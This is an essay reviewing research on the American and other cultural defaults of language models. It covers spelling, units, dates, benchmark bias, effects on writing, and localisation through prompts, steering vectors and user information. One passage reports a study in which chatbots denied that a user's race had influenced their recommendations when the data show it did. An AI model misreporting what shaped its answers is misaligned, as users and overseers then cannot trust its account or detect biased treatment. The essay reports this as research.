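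"Obsessed" is a strong word for the overall result, in which Japan came up as a foreign country about 13,300 times in roughly 253,000 replies (5%), compared with 4% for the United States. The US figure leaves out American answers to English questions, because the researchers count English as an official language there. The lean towards Japan was very strong in English, where Japan came up in about 27% of replies, nearly as often as all the countries where English is official combined (31%).

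DiSCo also used English, so language does not explain why it found a British and American default. One simple reason is that Japan is not among DiSCo's 12 cultures, so no model could pick it. The questions also differ. "What do people usually have for breakfast?" is about ordinary life and mentions no place, so a model may answer for the people it treats as typical. "Choose yourself the place" calls for an example, so a model may pick a country with distinctive and well-documented traditions. A person from Ohio might likewise answer the first question with eggs and the second with a Japanese tea ceremony.

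The topics fit this explanation fairly well. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that the United States ranked ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. Japan did better on subjects such as the arts and food, where a question about "culture" more naturally calls for a distinctive example. Both results could come from the same model, which might treat British and American habits as ordinary life and Japanese ones as culture. Nobody has tested this directly, but a researcher could add Japanese options to DiSCo, or ask the questions about dances and food without telling the model to choose a place.

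### Effects on people's writing

Users can usually see a default in a chatbot's answer and ask for something else. Autocomplete gives them less control, because it suggests words while they are still deciding what to say and doesn't let them explain what they want. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) includes an illustration in which a writer who is about to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" instead.

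To test whether this happens in practice, researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through an online platform and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o.

| Participants | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 36 | 24 |
| American | 29 | 29 |

Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks. They described their favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A suggestion appeared in grey soon after they stopped typing, and they could accept it with a single key, reject it or keep typing. After accepting one, they had to type at least one character before the next appeared, so nobody could finish a task just by pressing the key repeatedly.

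The suggestions helped both groups write more efficiently, but helped the Americans more. They also made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Some of the change was in subject matter, such as a shift towards Western foods. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the suggestions led Indian participants to describe Indian food and festivals more as a Western outsider would.

Two groups that both use GPT-4o might start to write more alike because they pick up the model's style, even if that style is not especially American. To check whether the Indian essays had moved towards American writing, the researchers could compare them with essays that Americans wrote without suggestions.

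The groups were small. Each person wrote only four short texts in one session, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts after the suggestions stop. The Indian participants had joined an English-only platform, so they may have been more familiar with Western culture than most people in India. Writers who are less comfortable in English might accept more suggestions, or they might find Western ones less useful and ignore them.

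## Where in training the defaults arise

The most obvious source of a default is the text a model learns from. If writers mention dollars more often than any other currency, a model trained on their text should too. Later training could strengthen or weaken that preference, and so could the tests developers use to compare versions of a model. Nayeem and Rafiei traced the preference for American English through most of these stages. For units, dates and holidays, the evidence is fragmentary and comes from different models.

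### What the pretraining text explains

The share of American English in training text explains models' preference for it fairly well, since their answers are about as American as the text they learn from. Nayeem and Rafiei searched six pretraining collections for their pairs of American and British forms. American spellings ranged from 73% of the matches in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Where the two varieties use different words, the American word made up 61% to 75% of the matches.

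Units fit less well. Miao and colleagues found that models preferred metric units even for speeds, which web text mostly gives in imperial ones.

One possible reason is that a model's choice of unit depends on the kind of text it is continuing, not on how often each unit appears overall. In an invented example, a collection mentions speed 1,000 times. American news and motoring pages account for 800 mentions, 85% of them in miles per hour, and school exercises account for the other 200, only 10% of them in miles per hour. In total, 700 of the 1,000 mentions are in miles per hour. But a prompt that asks for a number and a unit looks like an exercise, so a model that had learned this pattern would answer in kilometres per hour 90% of the time. Miao and colleagues did not record the context of each mention, but the explanation fits the finding by Bui and colleagues that default units mostly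 depend on the place mentioned in the question.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, a model with public training text, about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the text, and none for some rare cultures. It also favoured extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named, sometimes where they did not belong. In these cases, naming the culture would not remove the default.

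Frequency in the training text seemed to help one Japanese model with recent eras, but it does not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models had trouble in Arabic with some names and other items that were common in their training text. Many of these words have several meanings. Amal, for example, is both a name and the Arabic word for "hope". Naous and Xu trace part of the problem to tokenizers that build their vocabularies by frequency, and they found that larger Arabic vocabularies made it worse. More Arabic text might therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

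How often a country appears may depend more on its wealth than its population. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked for place names in the captions and other text of five large image collections. The United States came first in four of them, with 14% to 21% of the entries that pointed to a single country, and Iceland came first in the fifth, with 10%. Among countries with at least a million people, a country's share of entries correlated at 0.78 on average with its share of GDP, and GDP was a better predictor than population. This may help explain why LocQA found the Democratic Republic of Congo under-represented despite its many French speakers. The American share also differed by language, at 20% in English Wikipedia entries and 8.5% in a sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones.

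### Before and after instruction tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models, including several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. To get the base models to answer, they began every prompt with three easy questions and answers, such as sums, that contained no clues about location. The tuned versions had higher global bias in every model family, but regional bias tended to fall, so the answers were spread more evenly among countries that share a language.

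The tuned models also listed more answers. This increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in global bias and 0.47 with the fall in regional bias, though the second correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards models for being helpful and inclusive, which leads them to offer alternatives, and that the models systematically choose the United States as the alternative.

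Longer lists could produce both changes without any stronger bias towards America. Suppose a question in Spanish has a different answer for each of Spain, Mexico, the United States and Argentina, and a model gives these answers weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. It picks its first answer at random in proportion to the weights, then picks any further answers the same way from those that remain. The table shows the average scores over many such questions.

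| Answers listed | Replies that include the US answer | Global bias | Size of regional bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

The model favors Spain and Mexico over the United States throughout, and its weights never change. Global bias still rises and regional bias still falls, as in LocQA.

The scoring may also produce part of the 0.95 correlation, because four of the 11 non-English languages have only one locale each. In Japanese, for example, the judge checks only for the Japanese and American answers. If it finds two different answers in a reply, one must be American, so counting answers is almost the same as counting American answers.

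A stronger lean is still possible. Researchers could test for it by asking both versions of a model for a single answer, or by counting how often each version adds other foreign countries. Wang and Suresh's results hint at longer lists rather than a stronger lean, because tuned American models that had to give one answer almost never described American rules in reply to a Chinese prompt.

### A measure that does not depend on length

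Nayeem and Rafiei measured the lean towards American English in a way that avoids this problem. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in one American or British form, and calculated how well each model predicted them:

Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(next piece | the text before it)

Here n is the number of pieces the tokenizer splits the sentence into, and a higher loss means the model gives the sentence a lower probability. If a sentence has ten pieces and using the British form halves its probability, its loss rises by log 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.07.

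Tokenizers usually split British forms into more pieces than American ones, which could distort this comparison. GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 2.57 pieces for the British words in the vocabulary pairs and 2.21 for the American ones. (Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The one in StableLM 2, a British model, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.) To remove the effect of length, Nayeem and Rafiei kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of pieces. All ten models they tested still assigned lower probability to the British versions.

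The ten models were the base and tuned versions of five families: Gemma, Ministral, Llama, StableLM and Falcon 3. In all five, the gap was larger after tuning. If tuning had no consistent effect, all five would move in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tuning caused the increase. Tuning might make models more confident in whichever form they already preferred. Researchers could check this by looking at the pairs where the base model preferred the British form. If that preference also grew after tuning, the change would not be specifically American.

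Data used after pretraining is a plausible source of these defaults. American forms made up 87% of the matches in public safety preference datasets and 84% in chat examples, compared with 72% in collections of mixed tasks. But commercial developers rarely publish their data, and the average American share across all the public datasets is no higher than in some pretraining text.

### Favouring the developer's side

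*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), a study of international disputes, found larger changes after pretraining. It compared the base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model has to pick which country acted more justifiably.

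Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order in which they appeared. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' preferences usually reversed as they should. They measured preference in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China, and −1 means the same odds against it.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral, at −0.15. The tuned version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After tuning, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

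Six out of seven is weak evidence, because coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven 12.5% of the time. Two of the six are also doubtful. The base version of Mistral hardly ever chose either of the permitted answers, so its preference is almost impossible to determine, and the base version of GLM may already have included some later training. Qwen was the only tuned model that clearly favoured China. A model that moved against China did not necessarily favour its own country. The tuned version of Mistral, which is French, disfavoured France when the prompt was in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when the prompt was in French (+0.45).

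Bladon and Bent acknowledge that tuning might expose a preference the base model already had, and that they cannot tell which step of later training is responsible.

These results apply only partly to units and dates. They suggest that later training can change a model's preferences a great deal, so counting what appears in the pretraining text isn't enough to predict its defaults. But developers may deliberately train a model on how to discuss their own government, and people who rate answers may have strong views about a border dispute. Neither influence is likely to affect a choice between miles and kilometres.

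A model's defaults often do not match its developer's country. StableLM 2 is British but writes mostly American English, and Chinese models often describe American rules when people ask in English. The lean towards Japan that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found also appears after fine-tuning, although few of the models they tested could have had a Japanese developer. For ordinary conventions, the language of the prompt and the mix of training examples probably matter more than the developer's nationality.

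### American conventions in the tests

Developers use standard tests to decide what data to train on and which version of a model to keep. If the tests contain mostly American conventions, these decisions could favour American defaults even when nobody intends it.

In the audit from October 2026 that also covered image captions, Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 widely used text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units of measurement. American forms made up 62.4% of the matches in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The other nine benchmarks fell in between. Spelling accounts for much of this in some benchmarks:

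| Benchmark | Subject | Questions with any match | American share without spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 25% | 83.3% |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 78% | 72.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 38% | 47.3% |
| MedQA | Medicine | 66% | 44.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 19% | 22.5% |

When spelling is excluded, the American majority disappears in the last three benchmarks, probably because science and medicine use metric units even in the United States. TruthfulQA has the highest American share, but few of its questions contain any of these conventions. The audit also counts "7 pm" as American, although people in Britain, India and Australia write times this way too, so the true American share is probably somewhat lower in benchmarks where times are common.

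Whether a benchmark that contains American conventions penalises others depends on how it is scored. In a multiple-choice test, the model only picks a letter, so its spelling and date format do not affect the score. DROP, by contrast, compares the text of the model's answer with a reference. Nayeem and Rafiei took 12 correct answers to 11 DROP questions and changed either the spelling or the order of a written date, without changing the meaning. The share that matched the reference exactly fell from 100% to 33.3%.

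With so few answers, the figure is very uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 36 to 92 percentage points. DROP also has a more lenient score that gives credit for each matching word, which fell only to 77.2. Reordering a date did not reduce the lenient score, but changing a spelling lowered it by an average of 46 points. On TruthfulQA, similar changes made little or no difference to whether the official scoring accepted an answer.

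The fall also applies only to rewritten answers, not to DROP as a whole. If 1% of a model's answers used a different but valid form and two-thirds of those lost their marks, its total score would fall by about 0.7 points. That is small, but developers often choose between versions less than a point apart.

A developer who optimises for exact matches would reward a model for using the reference's format. Most of the date, time and unit conventions in DROP are American, so this would usually favour American formats. But DROP answers often copy words from the passage, so the developer would reward British dates where the passage uses them. Nayeem and Rafiei did not train any models, so how much this affects real defaults is unknown. A developer could avoid the problem fairly easily by accepting equivalent spellings and dates.

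### Translating American and local content

Translation tests have a similar weakness, because many are built by translating English sentences into other languages. A model tested on Hindi may therefore never have to translate a sentence about India. In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) took 200 sentences from one such test, FLORES, and had GPT-5.5 replace the people, places and other details with ones from a chosen country. A person who knew the language and had lived in the country checked each version. The finished test covers 27 combinations of language, script and country.

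Chen and colleagues adapted the Hindi and Chinese sentences to several countries, including the United States. Thirty-two open models translated the original and adapted sentences into English. Two standard metrics, BLEU and chrF, measure how closely the translations match a reference. BLEU counts matching sequences of words or word pieces, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. The table shows how much the average scores for the adapted sentences differed from those for the originals.

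| Language | Country in the sentences | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | United States | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hindi | India | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Chinese | United States | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Chinese | Britain | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Chinese | China | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.3 | −2.2 |

Models translated sentences about the United States best in both languages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an American bias in the training data, but some of the gap arises because a model translating a sentence about China has to write Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, which it rarely has to do for a sentence about the United States.

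A Chinese speaker who checked translations by ten of the models found 277 errors in the sentences about China and 199 in those about the United States. Of the 78 extra errors, 54 were mistakes in writing Chinese names in Latin letters.

The comparison with Britain is fairer because British and American names both come from English. The same person found 279 errors in the British sentences, 80 more than in the American ones. Half of the extra errors involved names, and another 17 involved numbers and units, such as "pounds", which can mean weight or money. This supports the idea that models have learned American content better, although the British sentences may have contained more units or less famous names.

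In Cultivar, most models' average BLEU scores changed by less than about two points between the original and adapted sentences, but Aya Expanse 8B fell by 8.9 and Seed-X-PPO-7B by 9.7. Seed-X made about as many errors as the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 but had a much higher BLEU score. Chen and colleagues found no sign that Aya Expanse and Seed-X had memorised the wording of FLORES, but they suspect that training had fitted both models too closely to its style or sentence structure.

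### English in the middle layers

American defaults might also appear in other languages if a model internally translated every question into English, because it could pick up American assumptions in the process.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on about 90% English text, uses English internally. These models process text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction of the next word. The researchers applied that conversion to the earlier layers too, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word each layer would have predicted.

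In one example, the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only near the end. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2 and for translations into German, French and Russian.

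Wendler and colleagues think the model's middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages, but they do not conclude that it translates everything into English and back. The logit lens can only show a layer's contents as words from the model's vocabulary, so even a fairly neutral concept of a flower could appear as "flower". The experiment also used simple words with one obvious translation, and Llama 2 is now an old model whose training data had an unusually high share of English.

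Even if current models work this way, an English-like representation of a question need not lead to an American answer. The emergency number in Spain is the same whether the question is asked in English or Spanish. Naous and Xu also found that the gap between models' handling of Arab and Western items was smaller in English than in Arabic. If working through English were the main cause of Western preferences, English prompts should not have narrowed the gap.

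Researchers could test this more directly by asking a model in Spanish for the emergency number, without naming a country, and checking whether "911" becomes likely in the middle layers before "112" does. They could then suppress the English-like part of the representation and see whether the answer changes.

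## Getting a model to use the user's own conventions

Users can often override a default by naming their country. GPT-4o answered "orange" to a question in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the explicit-implicit localization gap, which is how much better a model localizes its answers when the prompt states the country than when only the language suggests it.

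### How large the gap is

The researchers varied the language of the prompt and whether it stated the country. For a user in Turkey, this gives four versions of each question:

| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "In which city do I most likely live?" | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The same statement and question in Turkish |

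The model had to choose between two options, such as Chicago and Istanbul, one of which was always American. The test has nearly 12,000 questions about names, cities, food and customs, and covers Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. The gap compares two of the four versions:

Gap = P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | question in the local language, country not stated)

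Most of the gaps across seven models from 2024 were above 10 percentage points. The largest was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though Aya was built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version, and from 37 to 20 between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

Because the formula changes both the language and the stated country at once, a model that reads Bengali poorly would show a gap even if naming the country made no difference. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) warns that comparisons between English and a local language mix general skill in the language with access to local knowledge. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by keeping the language fixed. In Portuguese, the small model Gemma 2 2B answered 26.2% of multiple-choice questions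 correctly when the prompt stated the country and 21.9% when it didn't. That gap is small mainly because the model did badly both times. Bounhar and colleagues also divide the gap by average performance so that a weak model does not look well adapted.

The gap also doesn't directly measure American bias. Without a stated country, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 55% to 62% of the time in the four languages other than English, where guessing would give 50%. In English, it chose the American option only 60% of the time. When the researchers offered five options, one from each country, it chose the American one in 22% of English prompts, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. The model mostly seems to have lacked a strong default country in this test, whereas models in LocQA often gave an American answer without being asked for one. GPT-4o declined to answer most of the questions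 about cities when it had no context, which is sensible because it couldn't know where the user lived.

Models often did not need to be told the country explicitly. Veselovsky and colleagues put one culturally specific word before the question, such as "baguette" or "euro" for France and "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, and the gap fell sharply for every model and language. Some of these words make the task too easy, since "Istanbul" could give away the answer to a question about the user's city. But a dish or a currency worked almost as well as naming the country, which suggests that the models had much of the knowledge and needed a clearer cue. CAPRI, by contrast, found that models could infer the country and still choose the wrong unit.

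The gap extends beyond facts and customs to gender. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models matched a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but leaned towards men when generating media in local languages.

### What stating the country costs

Naming the country also affects answers in ways the user may not want. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open-ended requests, including a bedtime story, a recipe for a local dish and an explanation of photosynthesis. They collected 30 replies to each and measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

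Stating the country made the replies more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's increase, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the margin of error. Some convergence is desirable, because 30 recipes for "a local dish" should have more in common once the prompt names the country. Convergence is harder to justify for questions about photosynthesis, and the averages do not separate the two kinds of request.

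The replies also became more stereotyped, according to GPT-4o, which judged them in pairs. In one example, a request for a local recipe produced a Tuscan bread soup when the prompt named no country, and shrimp and grits with "a little southern twist" when the user was American.

### Finding where the model localizes

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the part of Gemma 2 9B that makes an answer local. They used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one prompt into another. Suppose an English prompt asks for a common name "here" and offers (1) George and (2) Sergey, and the model picks George. The test then works as follows:

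1. Run the Russian translation of the prompt, with the options relabelled A and B. After a chosen layer, save the internal state at the last piece of the prompt.
2. Run the English prompt, but replace its state after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Record the answer, then repeat for every layer.

The different labels show what the saved state contained. If the model still answers "1", the patch had no effect. If it answers "B", the state already held the finished answer to the Russian prompt. If it answers "2", the state must have carried something like "the user is Russian" without the answer itself, because the label "2" exists only in the English prompt but the choice of Sergey came from the Russian one.

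Localized answers of this kind rose sharply around layer 23 of 42 and dropped away around layer 30. The same layers mattered when the saved state came from a prompt that stated the country, but the effect was stronger. This suggests that language and a stated country act through a similar mechanism, and that language is the weaker signal.

### Steering without naming the country

If a particular direction in the model's internal state represents "answer for Turkey", a developer could add it without changing the prompt. To find the direction, Veselovsky and colleagues ran many questions with and without "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average states:

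v = (1/n₁) Σ h(question with the country) − (1/n₀) Σ h(question without it)

Here h is the state at the last token of the prompt after a chosen layer, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of prompts of each type. The result, v, is a steering vector. While the model writes its answer, the developer replaces each state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

This example uses a state of two numbers, though a real one has thousands. If the average is (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it, then v = (2, −1). Adding v with α = 2 changes a state of (0, 4) to (4, 2). Subtracting the vector instead pushed the answers towards the United States.

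The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local option.

| Country | Two options: language only | Steered | Country stated | Five options: language only | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% | 42% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% | 23% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% | 29% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% | 29% | 53% | 84% |
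| United States | 60% | 74% | 90% | 22% | 60% | 85% |

With two options, steering recovered between a quarter (France) and just under two-thirds (Russia) of the improvement from stating the country. These fractions may overstate the effect of steering, because they come from the best layer and strength for each country.

A vector built only from questions about names also helped with cities and customs, and vectors built from English prompts worked in other languages. For a given country, the researchers also tried the average of all the other countries' vectors. This "universal" vector helped even with five answer options, raising Turkey's score from 29% to 44%. Steering away from America could explain an improvement with two options, but less easily with five, so the vector seems to carry some instruction to answer for the place that the language suggests.

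In open-ended writing, steered replies were more varied than replies to prompts that stated the country. GPT-4o also judged them less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. The samples were small, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Some examples came from the right region but the wrong country. The Turkish vector produced a Syrian dip and a dance from the Levant, the Russian vector produced a Ukrainian borscht, and the Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India.

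Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built their vectors from more specific parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into many features, each usually matching a recognisable concept. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They selected the features that best distinguished 22 countries and combined them into a vector for each country. Two model judges compared steered replies with replies to prompts that said "I am from" and the country. For Gemma 2 9B, steering won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. Combining steering with the stated country won 55% of comparisons against stating the country alone, and it helped most where steering alone had failed. For Egypt, steering alone won 5 comparisons and lost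 11, but combined with the stated country it won 13 and lost 5.

This looks better than Veselovsky and colleagues' result, where stating the country always beat steering, but the tests are scored differently. A multiple-choice question has one right option, while a judge of creative writing can give a reply a higher score for containing more of a culture. Khanuja and colleagues also chose the steering strength for each country by finding the lowest setting at which steering scored above stating the country, so the comparison favoured steering from the start.

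Steering can also damage a model's answers. Bounhar and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on Portuguese multiple-choice questions with a stated country from 26% to 43%, but cut its score on open-ended answers from 5.79 to 2.64 out of 10. Vectors learned from examples of better and worse answers avoided this loss. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which steered models with vectors for languages, concludes that steering is easy to apply but limited as a complete solution. Steering also requires access to a model's internal state, so neither users nor companies that rent a closed model can do it themselves.

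### What an assistant can tell about its user

Deployed assistants often have information that the test prompts lacked, such as the language of the app, a location, saved facts from earlier conversations and the user's name. Each can make an answer better or worse.

A user's language is the easiest signal to obtain. Wang and Suresh advise against treating it as direct evidence of which country's rules apply, because people keep their languages when they move.

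A location is more specific, and Okite and colleagues found that stating the country made nearly every answer to location-dependent questions fit the user. But models also use the location when it is irrelevant, which Col and Chan (2026) call location leakage in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models 100 requests that had nothing to do with place, and repeated them for users in 193 countries. Given the request "Write a metaphor involving time" from a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote, "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

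The researchers put the location in a profile above the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), or in both. The table shows how often the reply named the user's country.

| Model | Both | System prompt | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
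| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

Without a location, the rate was 0.04% or less. Col and Chan describe Llama's 31.7% as 793 times this baseline, but the multiple is not very informative. The baseline was bound to be tiny because, when no location was given, a reply counted only if it happened to name one particular country out of 193. The 22.3% reported for Llama with the profile alone is also doubtful. The paper counts 1,714 leaks in that test, which is 8.9% of 19,300 replies, so 22.3% could be correct only if the test used fewer replies.

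The true rates could be higher, because the search was for the country's name and would miss a story set in Sydney that never mentioned Australia. But the system prompt shown in the paper also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local detail. The study did not test an instruction to use the location only when it matters. Training two of the models to ignore the location changed their leakage by less than 0.2 percentage points.

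Col and Chan also replaced the country in the profile with the word "Unknown". Llama then used that word in up to 2.9% of its replies, in phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". They report this as 72 times the baseline and conclude that the profile's format affects the output even without a location. The examples support this conclusion, but the figure of 72 comes from comparing the word "Unknown" with the names of countries. A fair baseline would be how often Llama writes "unknown" when it has no profile.

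Whether a local reference is a fault depends on the purpose. Khanuja and colleagues took their requests from Veselovsky and colleagues' list, and their judges rewarded replies that reflected the target culture, but Col and Chan would count some of the same references as leakage.

### What a name suggests

Assistants see users' names in emails, CVs and saved memories. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite OpenAI's finding that the user's name is the most common item in ChatGPT's memory. They tested what models infer from 900 first names from 30 countries. They told each model "My name is [name]", then asked it about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. A model judge decided whether each reply favoured a particular culture, and agreed with human readers 95% of the time on a sample of 300.

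The effect of a name is the share of replies that favour its country when the name is given, minus the share that do so without any name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was about 0.4 to 0.5 for Korean and Russian names. An effect of 0.45 would mean, for example, that 5% of replies favoured Korea without a name and 50% did with a Korean name. Indian and Japanese names also had strong effects. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak effects, and in some models made replies less likely to favour those countries. Most individual names had little effect, and a small group accounted for much of the total.

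Many names are used in several countries, and the models tended to favour one of them. Replies to users called Mark leaned towards the United States 10.1% of the time and towards Canada 1.0%. For Juan, the figures were 13.9% for Mexico, 11.3% for the United States and 6.2% for Spain. A name can also reflect where a person's family came from rather than where the person grew up. It is therefore a much weaker cue for units or emergency numbers than the person's location.

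Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, examined when such inferences become unfair. They sent about 120,000 requests for American universities and neighbourhoods to seven chatbots. Some prompts stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of, say, a volunteer group, and some gave no indication. Stated race had the largest effect, but hints also changed the recommendations. The researchers then asked whether race had influenced the answer. For Black users, the neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended had the following average shares of Black residents:

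| What the model said about race | Average share of Black residents |
|---|---|
| It influenced the recommendations | 36.5% |
| It did not influence them | 17.1% |
| No racial cue in the prompt | 12.5% |

If the denials were accurate, the middle row would match the last. Every model showed the same kind of discrepancy for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. With all the cues removed, the recommendations resembled those for White users rather than being neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that assistants should disclose when identity has affected an answer and let users control it.

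An assistant can use the same saved fact to choose a date format and to apply American racial categories, although these are different matters and few people would feel stereotyped by an answer in Celsius. Someone who gives their nationality to get prices in rupees has not asked for Indian restaurants, but an assistant that stores only "user is Indian" has no record of why they gave it.

### An Indian engineer in Germany

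Suppose an engineer called Priya grew up in India, works in Munich and writes to her AI assistant in English. Her name suggests India, her location suggests Germany and many models associate her language with the United States. Even with all this information, a model could not pick one country whose conventions always suit her. She is paid in euros but sends her parents rupees. A question about public holidays could concern her leave in Munich or a visit to India. Both India and Germany put the day first, so if she writes 03/04/2026, she probably means 3 April rather than the American reading, March 4.

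Suppose she asks, "When does the tax year end?" An assistant could guess, ask, give more than one answer or follow a stored setting.

| Policy | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from her language | 31 December, as in the United States | Right for Germany by coincidence, but further American advice would mislead her |
| Guess from her name | 31 March, as in India | Wrong for her German taxes |
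| Ask | "Which country's taxes do you mean?" | Right, after an extra message |
| Give both | 31 December in Germany, 31 March in India | Right, if the model chooses these two countries |
| Follow a setting for Germany | 31 December | Right, unless she is asking about income in India |

Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

(1 − p) × L > a

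The assistant should ask rather than guess when (1 − p)L > a, where p is the chance that the guess is right, L is the burden on the user of a wrong answer and a is the burden of replying to a question. Suppose p is 0.7. If a wrong unit is about as annoying as a question, L = a and the left side is 0.3a, so the assistant should guess. If acting on the wrong tax year is 20 times as bad as having to reply to a question, the left side is 6a and it should ask.

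Deciding what to ask the user is difficult. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a study of ambiguous requests, includes instructions for a model to raise all the genuine ambiguities in one message. The model must not ask about anything with "a clear conventional default", but it also must not silently assume the most familiar reading. For Priya's question, these rules conflict if the model treats the American tax year as the conventional default. The model would need to recognise that a reading familiar from its training text may not be the usual one for its users.

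Giving both forms works best when they are short, as with "40 °C (104 °F)". Mor-Lan and colleagues found a habit of adding the United States, which could give Priya a tax answer that covers Germany and America but leaves out India. Wang and Suresh suggest a brief outline covering several countries when an assistant must answer before it knows which country applies. They also want researchers to check whether such measures help people notice a mismatch or just give them more work.

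A guess does less harm if the model states it. In their scoring rules for WildSEEK, Ceron and colleagues treat the country as unknown unless the question contains a clear cue, such as an American state or the W-2 tax form, and they accept an American answer if it is prominently labelled as applying only to the United States. If the model replied, "In Germany, it ends on 31 December", Priya would know which country it had assumed and could correct it in a few words.

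For units, dates and clock times, a stored setting is usually the best choice. Ordinary software would give Priya the tag en-DE (English, Germany) and let her override individual items. An assistant could likewise keep her units, currency and country of tax residence as separate entries. It could also look them up only when an answer needs them, which might reduce leakage, though Col and Chan tested only locations that were present in every prompt. If Priya moves back to Bengaluru and nobody updates the entries, her assistant will keep giving her German tax dates.

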